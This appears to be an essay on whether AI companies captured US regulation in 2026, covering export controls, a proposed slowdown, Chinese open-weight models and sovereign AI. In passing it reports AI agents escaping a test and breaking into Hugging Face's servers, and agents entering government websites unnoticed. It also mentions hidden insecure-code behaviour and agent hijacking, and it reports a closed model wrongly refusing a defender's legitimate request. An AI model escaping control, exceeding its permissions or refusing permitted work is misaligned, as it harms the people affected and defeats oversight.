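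A more popular rival explanation is that the government is punishing Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have allowed the use of its models in autonomous weapons systems. EFF, a digital-rights group, says Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its models to spy on Americans. EFF calls the sanctions clear retaliation and treats the export controls as a further step in the same campaign. A court had temporarily blocked the sanctions, which EFF says would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

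Several facts support this explanation. The administration had until then been proud of leaving AI exports alone, and according to Just Security, it was unclear why it had singled out Anthropic's models. The legal reasoning was also odd. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The department did not explain in its letter what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

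Other facts count against this explanation. Lawfare considers the order's probable legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the Pentagon's label. A different department issued the order, after a specific report from outside the government, and lifted it once Anthropic had built a new classifier. Officials soon showed similar caution towards OpenAI, although OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order with no notice. That difference is consistent with favouritism, but also with officials having learned from the first episode that a sudden order switches off a product for the whole world.

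A less restrictive measure was available, since the government used one two weeks later. It could have asked Anthropic to fix the classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale, and imposed an order if the company refused. Choosing the harsher measure first is consistent with either a grudge or haste, and the department's records could help show which it was. If officials discussed the Pentagon dispute when they drafted the letter, or ignored comparable jailbreaks in other companies' models, retaliation would be the better explanation. Based on public information, capture by Anthropic is the least likely explanation for the order, but it is still unclear whether the cause was punishment, error or sincere alarm.

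#### Can capture backfire?

In response, Mises Wire argues that Anthropic encouraged the state to take control of AI and then could not control what it had created. Ng argues more mildly that a company that markets its product as a bomb makes the government more likely to believe it and impose export controls. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, since Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared on 10 June, two days before the government blocked Anthropic's AI.

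Ng's version is plausible, because an official who had spent two months hearing how dangerous Mythos was had good reason to take the Amazon report seriously. But it concerns the effects of Anthropic's warnings, and it would be equally true if they had all been accurate and selfless.

The stronger version, that the order is itself a sign of capture, has two problems. First, Anthropic did not create the power that hurt it. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. Second, Amodei asked for something quite different in June. He asked for testing by a qualified third party, a power to block models only for four named risks, and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order came with none of these, and one could reasonably cite it as an example of what those protections are meant to prevent.

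The capture theory is also impossible to disprove if a rule that helps Anthropic counts as evidence of capture and a rule that hurts Anthropic counts as evidence of capture that backfired. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a company that lobbies for an advantage and gets a ban has at most attempted capture.

The accusation of regulatory capture would be much weaker if Anthropic supported rules that cost it a larger share of its revenue than they cost its challengers, and kept supporting them once it was paying those costs. The accusation would be much stronger if internal documents described regulation as a way to keep rivals out, or if Anthropic lobbied to remove exemptions for smaller firms. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53 with its exemption for smaller firms, and it kept asking for regulation after June, when it had more reason than anyone to regret doing so. But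 it has also asked for a kind of help that would be very valuable to the leading company.

### The slowdown and the antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading companies improve their models more slowly, because AI was playing a growing role in building new AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

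Under the second step, competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the class action that four consumers filed over these events on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

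#### Who would gain

A slowdown can help or hurt the leading company, depending on what it limits. Suppose the second-placed company, at its current speed, needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If both must halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs twelve months to close it. A cap on the rate of progress therefore extends the leader's advantage, whereas a cap on capability until safety work is done shrinks it, because the leader must stop at the cap while the others catch up.

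Amodei's plan contains some of each. It calls for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, but it also calls for outsiders to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe, which could hold a leader back while its rivals catch up. He says that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This aim is sensible if any company that slows down alone will lose customers to one that doesn't, but cartels also offer their members this kind of protection from competition.

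Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern may be genuine and that commercial incentives push companies towards carelessness. He objects that Anthropic wants to set the speed of a race it is currently winning. In his newsletter, he also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf seems right to treat sincerity as compatible with self-interest. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but one company can be both. If a chief executive honestly believes that his company is the safest, much the same policy will satisfy his conscience and benefit his company's share price.

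Sacks was harsher, telling the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson in The Alpena News. He also denied that METR, a non-profit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Erickson makes a good point that Amodei asks for audits, whose cost is largely fixed, but says nothing about legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore fall more heavily on Anthropic. Erickson is less convincing when he infers that Anthropic is behind the movement to regulate it because its investors overlap with the donors to AI safety groups. One of his examples is a researcher who left Anthropic in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. It would be strange for Anthropic to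 have wanted that weeks before selling its shares.

#### Whether the companies needed an exemption

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about an antitrust exemption. Most rejected the idea, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. A company can already request a business review letter from the Justice Department to learn whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* decision, in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous, and the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

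The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. So a less restrictive measure than an exemption was available for sharing test results or reporting methods. An agreement on speed is harder to fit within existing law, and Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. If a limit on speed is necessary, the government could set it after hearing from the companies' customers and smaller competitors, and the companies would not have to agree on one.

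The officials who would have had to help were unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

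There was also opposition within the industry. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join a coordinated slowdown. A cartel would be fragile with such a large competitor outside it.

This case comes closest to fitting the accusation of capture. Established companies asked the state for relief from a law that protects their customers, on terms that could have preserved their lead. Milder measures would have covered much of what they said they needed. They may still have been right about the danger. But policy did not move in their direction, so this was at most a failed attempt at capture.

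### The White House commitment of 29 September

Two weeks after Ferguson's remarks, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The document is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that the government may one day turn the steps into law.

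The commitment is hardly a barrier to entry, because it binds only the companies that signed it and requires nothing of start-ups. If it is a product of capture, it is the corrosive kind, which weakens rules. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) makes roughly that case. No public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks the commitment. The signatories include OpenAI, whose agents had recently entered government websites without the company noticing. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting since July to design their own standards body.

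The companies did benefit, since a voluntary promise is less burdensome than a law and makes a law seem less urgent. It is less clear who asked for it. The day before the signing, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, wanted more than it got. Trump has favoured light regulation throughout, so he may not have needed persuading. There is also a respectable public-interest argument for the result, which Londono (2026) considers good in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

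Officials passed over a stricter alternative here, so the usual question about less restrictive measures has to be reversed. They could have kept the commitment voluntary and still had the audit reports sent to CAISI, which already tests the companies' models. This would have burdened the companies little and given the government much more information. Its omission is the best evidence for corrosive capture, although someone would still have to show that the companies asked for it to be left out.

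Not all of the government has been lenient with the companies. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported the day after the signing that the FTC was investigating the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Capture explains the commitment no better than a friendly bargain between an industry and a president who dislikes regulation. A draft showing that the companies had struck out a duty to report to the government would change that assessment.

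## The proposal to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. Of the restrictions American officials considered that year, this one would have most clearly helped closed developers, because it would have removed the cheapest substitutes for their products without restricting the products themselves. In Stigler's example, butter producers would similarly like the state to suppress margarine. By late November the administration had not imposed a ban, although two House committees were asking for narrower limits.

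### What K3 could do and what it cost

Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July and released the weights eleven days later. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, noted in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind those two models. He thought the American lead had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

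K3 was not especially cheap. The Decoder gives its price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price is 30% of Fable 5's, but higher than the $4.40 that Fortune (2026) reports for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and the $0.87 it reports for DeepSeek V4. Price per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens to do the same job. K3 cost about $0.94 per task, roughly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. The older Chinese models were therefore a greater threat to American developers on price. K3 threatened them mainly because it was nearly as good as their best models and customers could run it themselves.

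Kimi K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) includes a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models are scored on how far they get towards a complete exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

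The two institutes also gave K3 the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used on Mythos Preview. K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3's performance was similar to that of Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic sold before Mythos, in AISI's April tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

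### Who wanted a ban

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, an export blacklist, and had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. These plans are older than K3, so Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable 5 can't have been the original reason for them.

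The most direct evidence that closed developers asked for a ban comes from one anonymous source. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026), in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手*, summarises the Axios report and includes the source's remark that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies propose banning open models. In that remark, the source does not name any laboratory or say who the allies are.

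David Sacks made the accusation openly on 19 July, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Tom's Hardware. As an outside adviser to the White House he may well have heard such requests, but he was also using K3 to argue against AI regulation in general. Two days earlier he had said Americans were "tying" themselves "in knots" with rules while China caught up. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that too much regulation was not the reason China was catching up. The dates support Marcus, because the Commerce Department first restricted a frontier model on 12 June, about five weeks before K3 came out, and that order lasted less than three weeks.

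Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, described a quieter way to keep Chinese models out. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder. He added that officials should not scare off the big cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". The Decoder reported in another article that Ball was predicting what the administration would do, although the post sounds like advice, and that he called banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion".

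The method would suit a captured regulator, whether Ball meant it as advice or as a forecast. Suppose a bank stops using GLM-5.2 because its supervisor has hinted at trouble. The bank has little to challenge in court because nobody has forbidden anything, and officials need not publish an analysis that outsiders could test. A closed developer may gain the bank's business with no record that it asked officials to intervene. With a formal ban, critics could at least compare the text with what developers had lobbied for.

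### The distillation complaint

American developers say that Chinese companies did not make all of this progress on their own. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer might make as many exchanges as the average account did, about 670, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect.

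On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5 on an industrial scale. He said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had accessed export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models.

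Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, three in June before the export control order and the rest in the first half of July. That was too short a time to shape the long first stage of K3's training. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes Lambert's conclusion that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". According to SmarterX, even Ball, whose employer competes with Moonshot, said that distillation alone could not explain K3's performance. Moonshot credits changes to the model's design and training, which it says make K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2.

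Distillation may still have helped. The last stage of training uses far fewer examples than the first, so a few weeks of Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 at that stage. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused Moonshot of distilling American models since at least mid-2025. They repeated the charge that it used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, and described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy.

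The three agencies have intelligence that outsiders lack, but they were careless with at least one date. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many Fable 5 answers went to accounts it attributes to Moonshot, and when. K3's weakness at exploits doesn't show whether Moonshot copied Fable 5, because copying would have yielded few exploits and a laboratory that was a few months behind would have the same weakness.

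### Protecting research or protecting sales

The economic case for stopping distillation is reasonable even if distillation explains only a little of K3's ability. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained a 1,000-token answer, the whole collection would cost $800,000 at Fable 5's price, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If a competitor can buy even a modest part of a model's ability that cheaply, investors have less reason to fund the next model.

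Ball made a broader version of this argument when he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Cheap alternatives reduce the profits of closed developers, who then have less to spend on research and find it harder to raise money. Lambert accepts this effect and welcomes it, because it gives society more time to deal with new abilities and leaves less power with a few laboratories. Stout doubts that the effect will be large. He argues that customers who need the best model will keep paying for it, and that Linux reproduced many functions of Windows without ending investment in software. But his argument depends on how long the leader stays ahead. A developer with only three months before a cheap equivalent appears may not recover its costs, however much customers value its model in that time.

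Lambert thinks the campaign against distillation has nevertheless become regulatory capture. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) writes that "the only solutions on the table massively benefit the organizations pushing for it". He says Anthropic has published accusations with little technical evidence and attached policy recommendations to them. He also argues that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it claims, the company should be able to secure its own API.

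The last argument is weak, since a powerful model doesn't necessarily make it easy to tell fraudulent customers from honest ones. Lambert is right that Anthropic would benefit from a government ban on the companies it accuses, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics would also have to show that Anthropic's lobbying moved policy away from the public interest. Lambert has a stake too, as his newsletter business later signed an industry letter in favour of open weights. He also treats punishing the accused companies as equivalent to banning nearly all Chinese open-weight models, which is more reasonable than it sounds because American firms that build on these models rely on getting improved versions.

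A ban based on a model's country of origin is nonetheless a poor remedy for distillation, because it would exclude Chinese models whose developers copied nothing and still allow American models whose developers copied a great deal. Distillation is also an ordinary technique when the original model's owner allows it. According to Fortune, the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its model Inkling.

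Narrower remedies exist. The Atlantic Council suggests prosecuting the use of fraudulent accounts and, where the law applies, the theft of trade secrets. Stout would leave most of the work to the companies that own the APIs, because they can see payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can. He warns that shielding them from competition would give them less reason to improve their security. The September advisory recommends that developers look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Anthropic had abandoned a similar practice in June. Altering responses is easier to justify against a fraudulent account, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would again have no way of knowing that it was happening.

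### Security tests of Chinese models

People who consider Chinese models unsafe may worry that a model will harm its user or that the user will harm others with it. Tests support both worries to some extent, but a ban on business use would mainly reduce the risk to users.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported security shortcomings and censorship that might pose risks to developers and consumers. One danger is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Evaluating each model is therefore more informative than knowing which country it comes from.

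Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could in principle train a model to write subtly insecure code only in certain circumstances, and a tester who never created those circumstances would not notice. This is a good reason to keep an unfamiliar model away from a power station's control systems, but a much weaker reason to keep it from summarising complaints about holiday rentals. Another common fear is that Chinese technology will send users' data to China, but the House committees accept that running the model on American servers substantially reduces this risk.

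Misuse is the more serious danger, and it grew quickly after K3. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anyone can remove the new model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier. If defenders had repaired 5% of their remaining vulnerable systems each week during that time, they would have repaired about 68% by the time the open-weight equivalent arrived.

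But the people most likely to misuse the model would ignore an American ban. The committee cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American companies such as Airbnb to use DeepSeek would not have prevented these break-ins.

A ban could even hurt cybersecurity defenders. When some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers, as Just Security recounts. The weak safeguards that worried CAISI were useful in this case.

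Publishing test results sooner would help users judge these risks. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the government held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The joint assessment of K3 came out seven days after the model's release.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

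Companies that use open models responded almost immediately to the reports of a ban. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that cutting off foreign models would "entrench incumbents". Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 had signed it, according to Microsoft.

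The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their own data. They concede that nobody can recall a released model, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect. On distillation, they ask lawmakers to address unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and not restrict the technique.

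Most of the signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia makes the chips that open models run on, Dell makes the servers, and Replit builds its product on other companies' models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. DoorDash, which signed later, uses Chinese models in its business. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, thought that everyone involved had a business interest in preventing a ban, and was not persuaded by the talk of democracy and American leadership.

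OpenAI and Google signed the letter after the first day, which is evidence against the theory that the closed developers were united behind a ban. Eight of the eleven launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing also signed. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, since the government had just delayed GPT-5.6 and a ban would have given officials more control over which models companies could offer. The letter was also easy for OpenAI and Google to sign because it does not mention China.

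Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei published a separate statement on 27 July denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called such bans protectionist and said the attackers who worry him are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders, particularly in biology, where a defence might take years.

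Just Security considers this an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors, because the government could use unproven allegations of distillation to ban Chinese models one company at a time. Amodei did not ask for that, but he asked only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior", and a sanction on Moonshot would fit that description.

Amodei's proposal for testing could have a larger effect. When a closed model fails a safety test, its owner can add a classifier, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open-weight model can add one too, but anyone who downloads the model can remove it. If officials test the model without its safeguards and can block whatever fails, the developer may have to make the model less capable to pass. Amodei mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, that might make open models safer. Until such methods work, officials using the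 same test could approve a closed model and block an equally capable open one, American or Chinese. That might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would also give Anthropic much of the commercial benefit of a ban that the company says it opposes.

### What the law can stop

A file that thousands of people have already copied is an awkward thing to prohibit. Stout observes that the available legal tools mostly apply to transactions, services and distribution. This is roughly how far each one reaches:

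| Tool | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Use by federal agencies and, if the rule extends to them, contractors on federal work | Use by other businesses and individuals |
| Entity List | American exports to the developer, such as chips and software | Americans downloading weights that the developer has published |
| Technology supply chain order | Sales of access by the developer, and perhaps hosting by American cloud companies | Private use of existing copies, and hosting abroad |
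| Emergency economic powers | Payments to the developer and other dealings with it | Possibly the sharing of the weights, because of an exemption for informational materials |
| Warnings from regulators | Use by cautious firms such as banks | Use by anyone prepared to accept the risk |

Placing a company on the Entity List may slow its next model by making chips harder to buy, but it does little to restrict models the company has already published. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2, and Zhipu still produced the September model that rivalled Mythos Preview.

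A supply chain order would reach further. The Commerce Department used one against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, and could use another to stop American companies from hosting K3. Since most people use K3 through a hosting company, this would affect most American users. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials could also label Chinese models a supply chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a similar label in March.

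The president's emergency powers come from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let him restrict the exchange of informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A court would have to decide whether the exemption covers model weights. If it does, the government could still block payments, but Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

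Just Security proposes sending complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission instead, which can exclude imports that infringe American intellectual property. This would at least require the accuser to present evidence. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over data sent across the internet, so it may be unable to block downloads.

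Congress has considered strengthening these tools. In April Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill directing the government to identify companies in China and Russia that improperly distil American models, and to consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A milder bill in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

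### The House report of November

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

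The chairmen compare these models to the telecommunications equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is a useful warning about delay. The chairmen add that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. But a company can replace a model by downloading a new one, if a good one exists, whereas carriers had to buy new equipment. A downloaded model also keeps working without its maker's cooperation. Users depend on Chinese developers mostly for future versions, which the developers could make more expensive or stop sharing. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

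The chairmen's recommendations are narrower than the ban officials discussed in July. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen also want companies to inventory the AI components in their products, and the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. These measures address the risks to users without taking cheap models away from every start-up, although a contractor that does a little federal work might find it simpler to drop Chinese models altogether.

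They also call for a national effort to build American open-weight models. If it succeeded, customers who now use Qwen or Kimi would have a domestic alternative, and OpenAI and Anthropic would face new low-priced competition at home, so closed developers seeking protection would have little reason to ask for such an effort.

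## Sovereign AI as protection against a foreign cutoff

The House chairmen were worried about American companies that rely on Chinese developers for their next model. Most other countries already rely on American suppliers in the same way, and not only for models. Sovereign AI is meant to end that reliance. The protection a country gets depends on what it replaces, because losing access to a model causes harm within seconds, while losing the supply of new chips may not cause harm for years.

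### Where supply can stop

An AI service depends on several layers of supply, and a foreign company or government can interrupt most of them. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Brause and Mulani) compared 12 countries and blocs and rated only the United States and China fully sovereign. Even that rating is generous, because the United States imports nearly all of its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan to make advanced chips, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tanks Brookings and CEPS. The report concludes that almost no country could supply every layer itself.

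For most countries other than those two, the position is roughly as follows. The times are estimates.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | How soon it would hurt | How long replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States, and to a lesser extent Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | After months or years, because installed chips keep running | A decade or more for the most advanced |
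| Energy | Mostly domestic suppliers, and neighbours that export power or fuel | At once in a blackout, otherwise as a limit on growth | Several years for new plants and grid connections |
| Data centres | A foreign owner or operator | Within hours | One to several years |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a US order to them | Within hours | Months to years |
| Models | The developer, or an order to the developer | At the next request | Days to adopt a rival's model, years to build a national one |
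| Applications | The software company, or whoever supplies its model | At once for online software | Weeks to months |
| Skilled people | Nobody directly, though foreign employers can outbid local ones | Over years | Five to ten years |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. American companies design the best ones, Taiwan makes them, South Korea supplies the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan build the machines that chip factories need. Kazakhstan waited much longer than planned for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The EU's proposed Chips Act 2.0 would limit the time for permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for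 Digital Markets* (2026), but construction would still have to follow.

Energy is mostly a domestic problem. Data centres use 2.5% of the EU's electricity, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package*, and permits, crowded grids and local opposition usually delay new ones. The EU hopes to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, as Chandler (2026) reports in *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*. Nvidia's ready-made "AI factories" can sometimes be running in 90 days, presumably where a building and a power supply are already available.

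A country can have plenty of data centres and still lose the cloud services that run in them. Customers who have built their systems around one company's tools find it slow and expensive to leave. Access to AI models can be cut off even faster. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that, according to a White House official who spoke to Politico, the June order came only after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. So Anthropic had a few hours' warning, but its foreign customers had none, and any application built on the two models stopped working when the models did.

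Skilled people are the only layer that a foreign government can't withdraw suddenly. But they do leave gradually, for better pay and more compute, and a country that has lost them can't use the other layers well.

The damage from losing a layer depends on how long the gap is between existing supplies running out and a replacement being ready. If Europe could no longer buy chips, and its installed chips lasted five years while a substitute took ten, it would have five years to prepare and then five years of shortage. A cloud suspension leaves no time to prepare, because the service stops the same day and a large organisation may need a year to move. The June cutoff lasted nineteen days, so only the layers that fail quickly mattered.

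### What governments said in June and what they did

After the order, Mark Carney warned against having only one option, and Henna Virkkunen called the cutoff "another wake-up call" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model until a foreign government switched it off. Emmanuel Macron argued at the G7 summit that week that regulating AI had become imperative. Regulation is a different remedy from sovereign AI, because a French or European rule would not bind the US Commerce Department.

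Some governments did change suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service replaced the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. But the larger measures were under way before the order. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) came out on 3 June, nine days before it. Canada published its national strategy, *AI for All*, in the same week as the order, too soon for it to have been a response. Kerry counts 46 countries publicly funding about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026, and many of those projects must also have started before the order.

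Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, remembers a similar reaction when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much foreign internet traffic American intelligence collected. Customers looked for European providers, and Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The precedent is discouraging for anyone who expects anger to produce independence. Thirteen years later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe.

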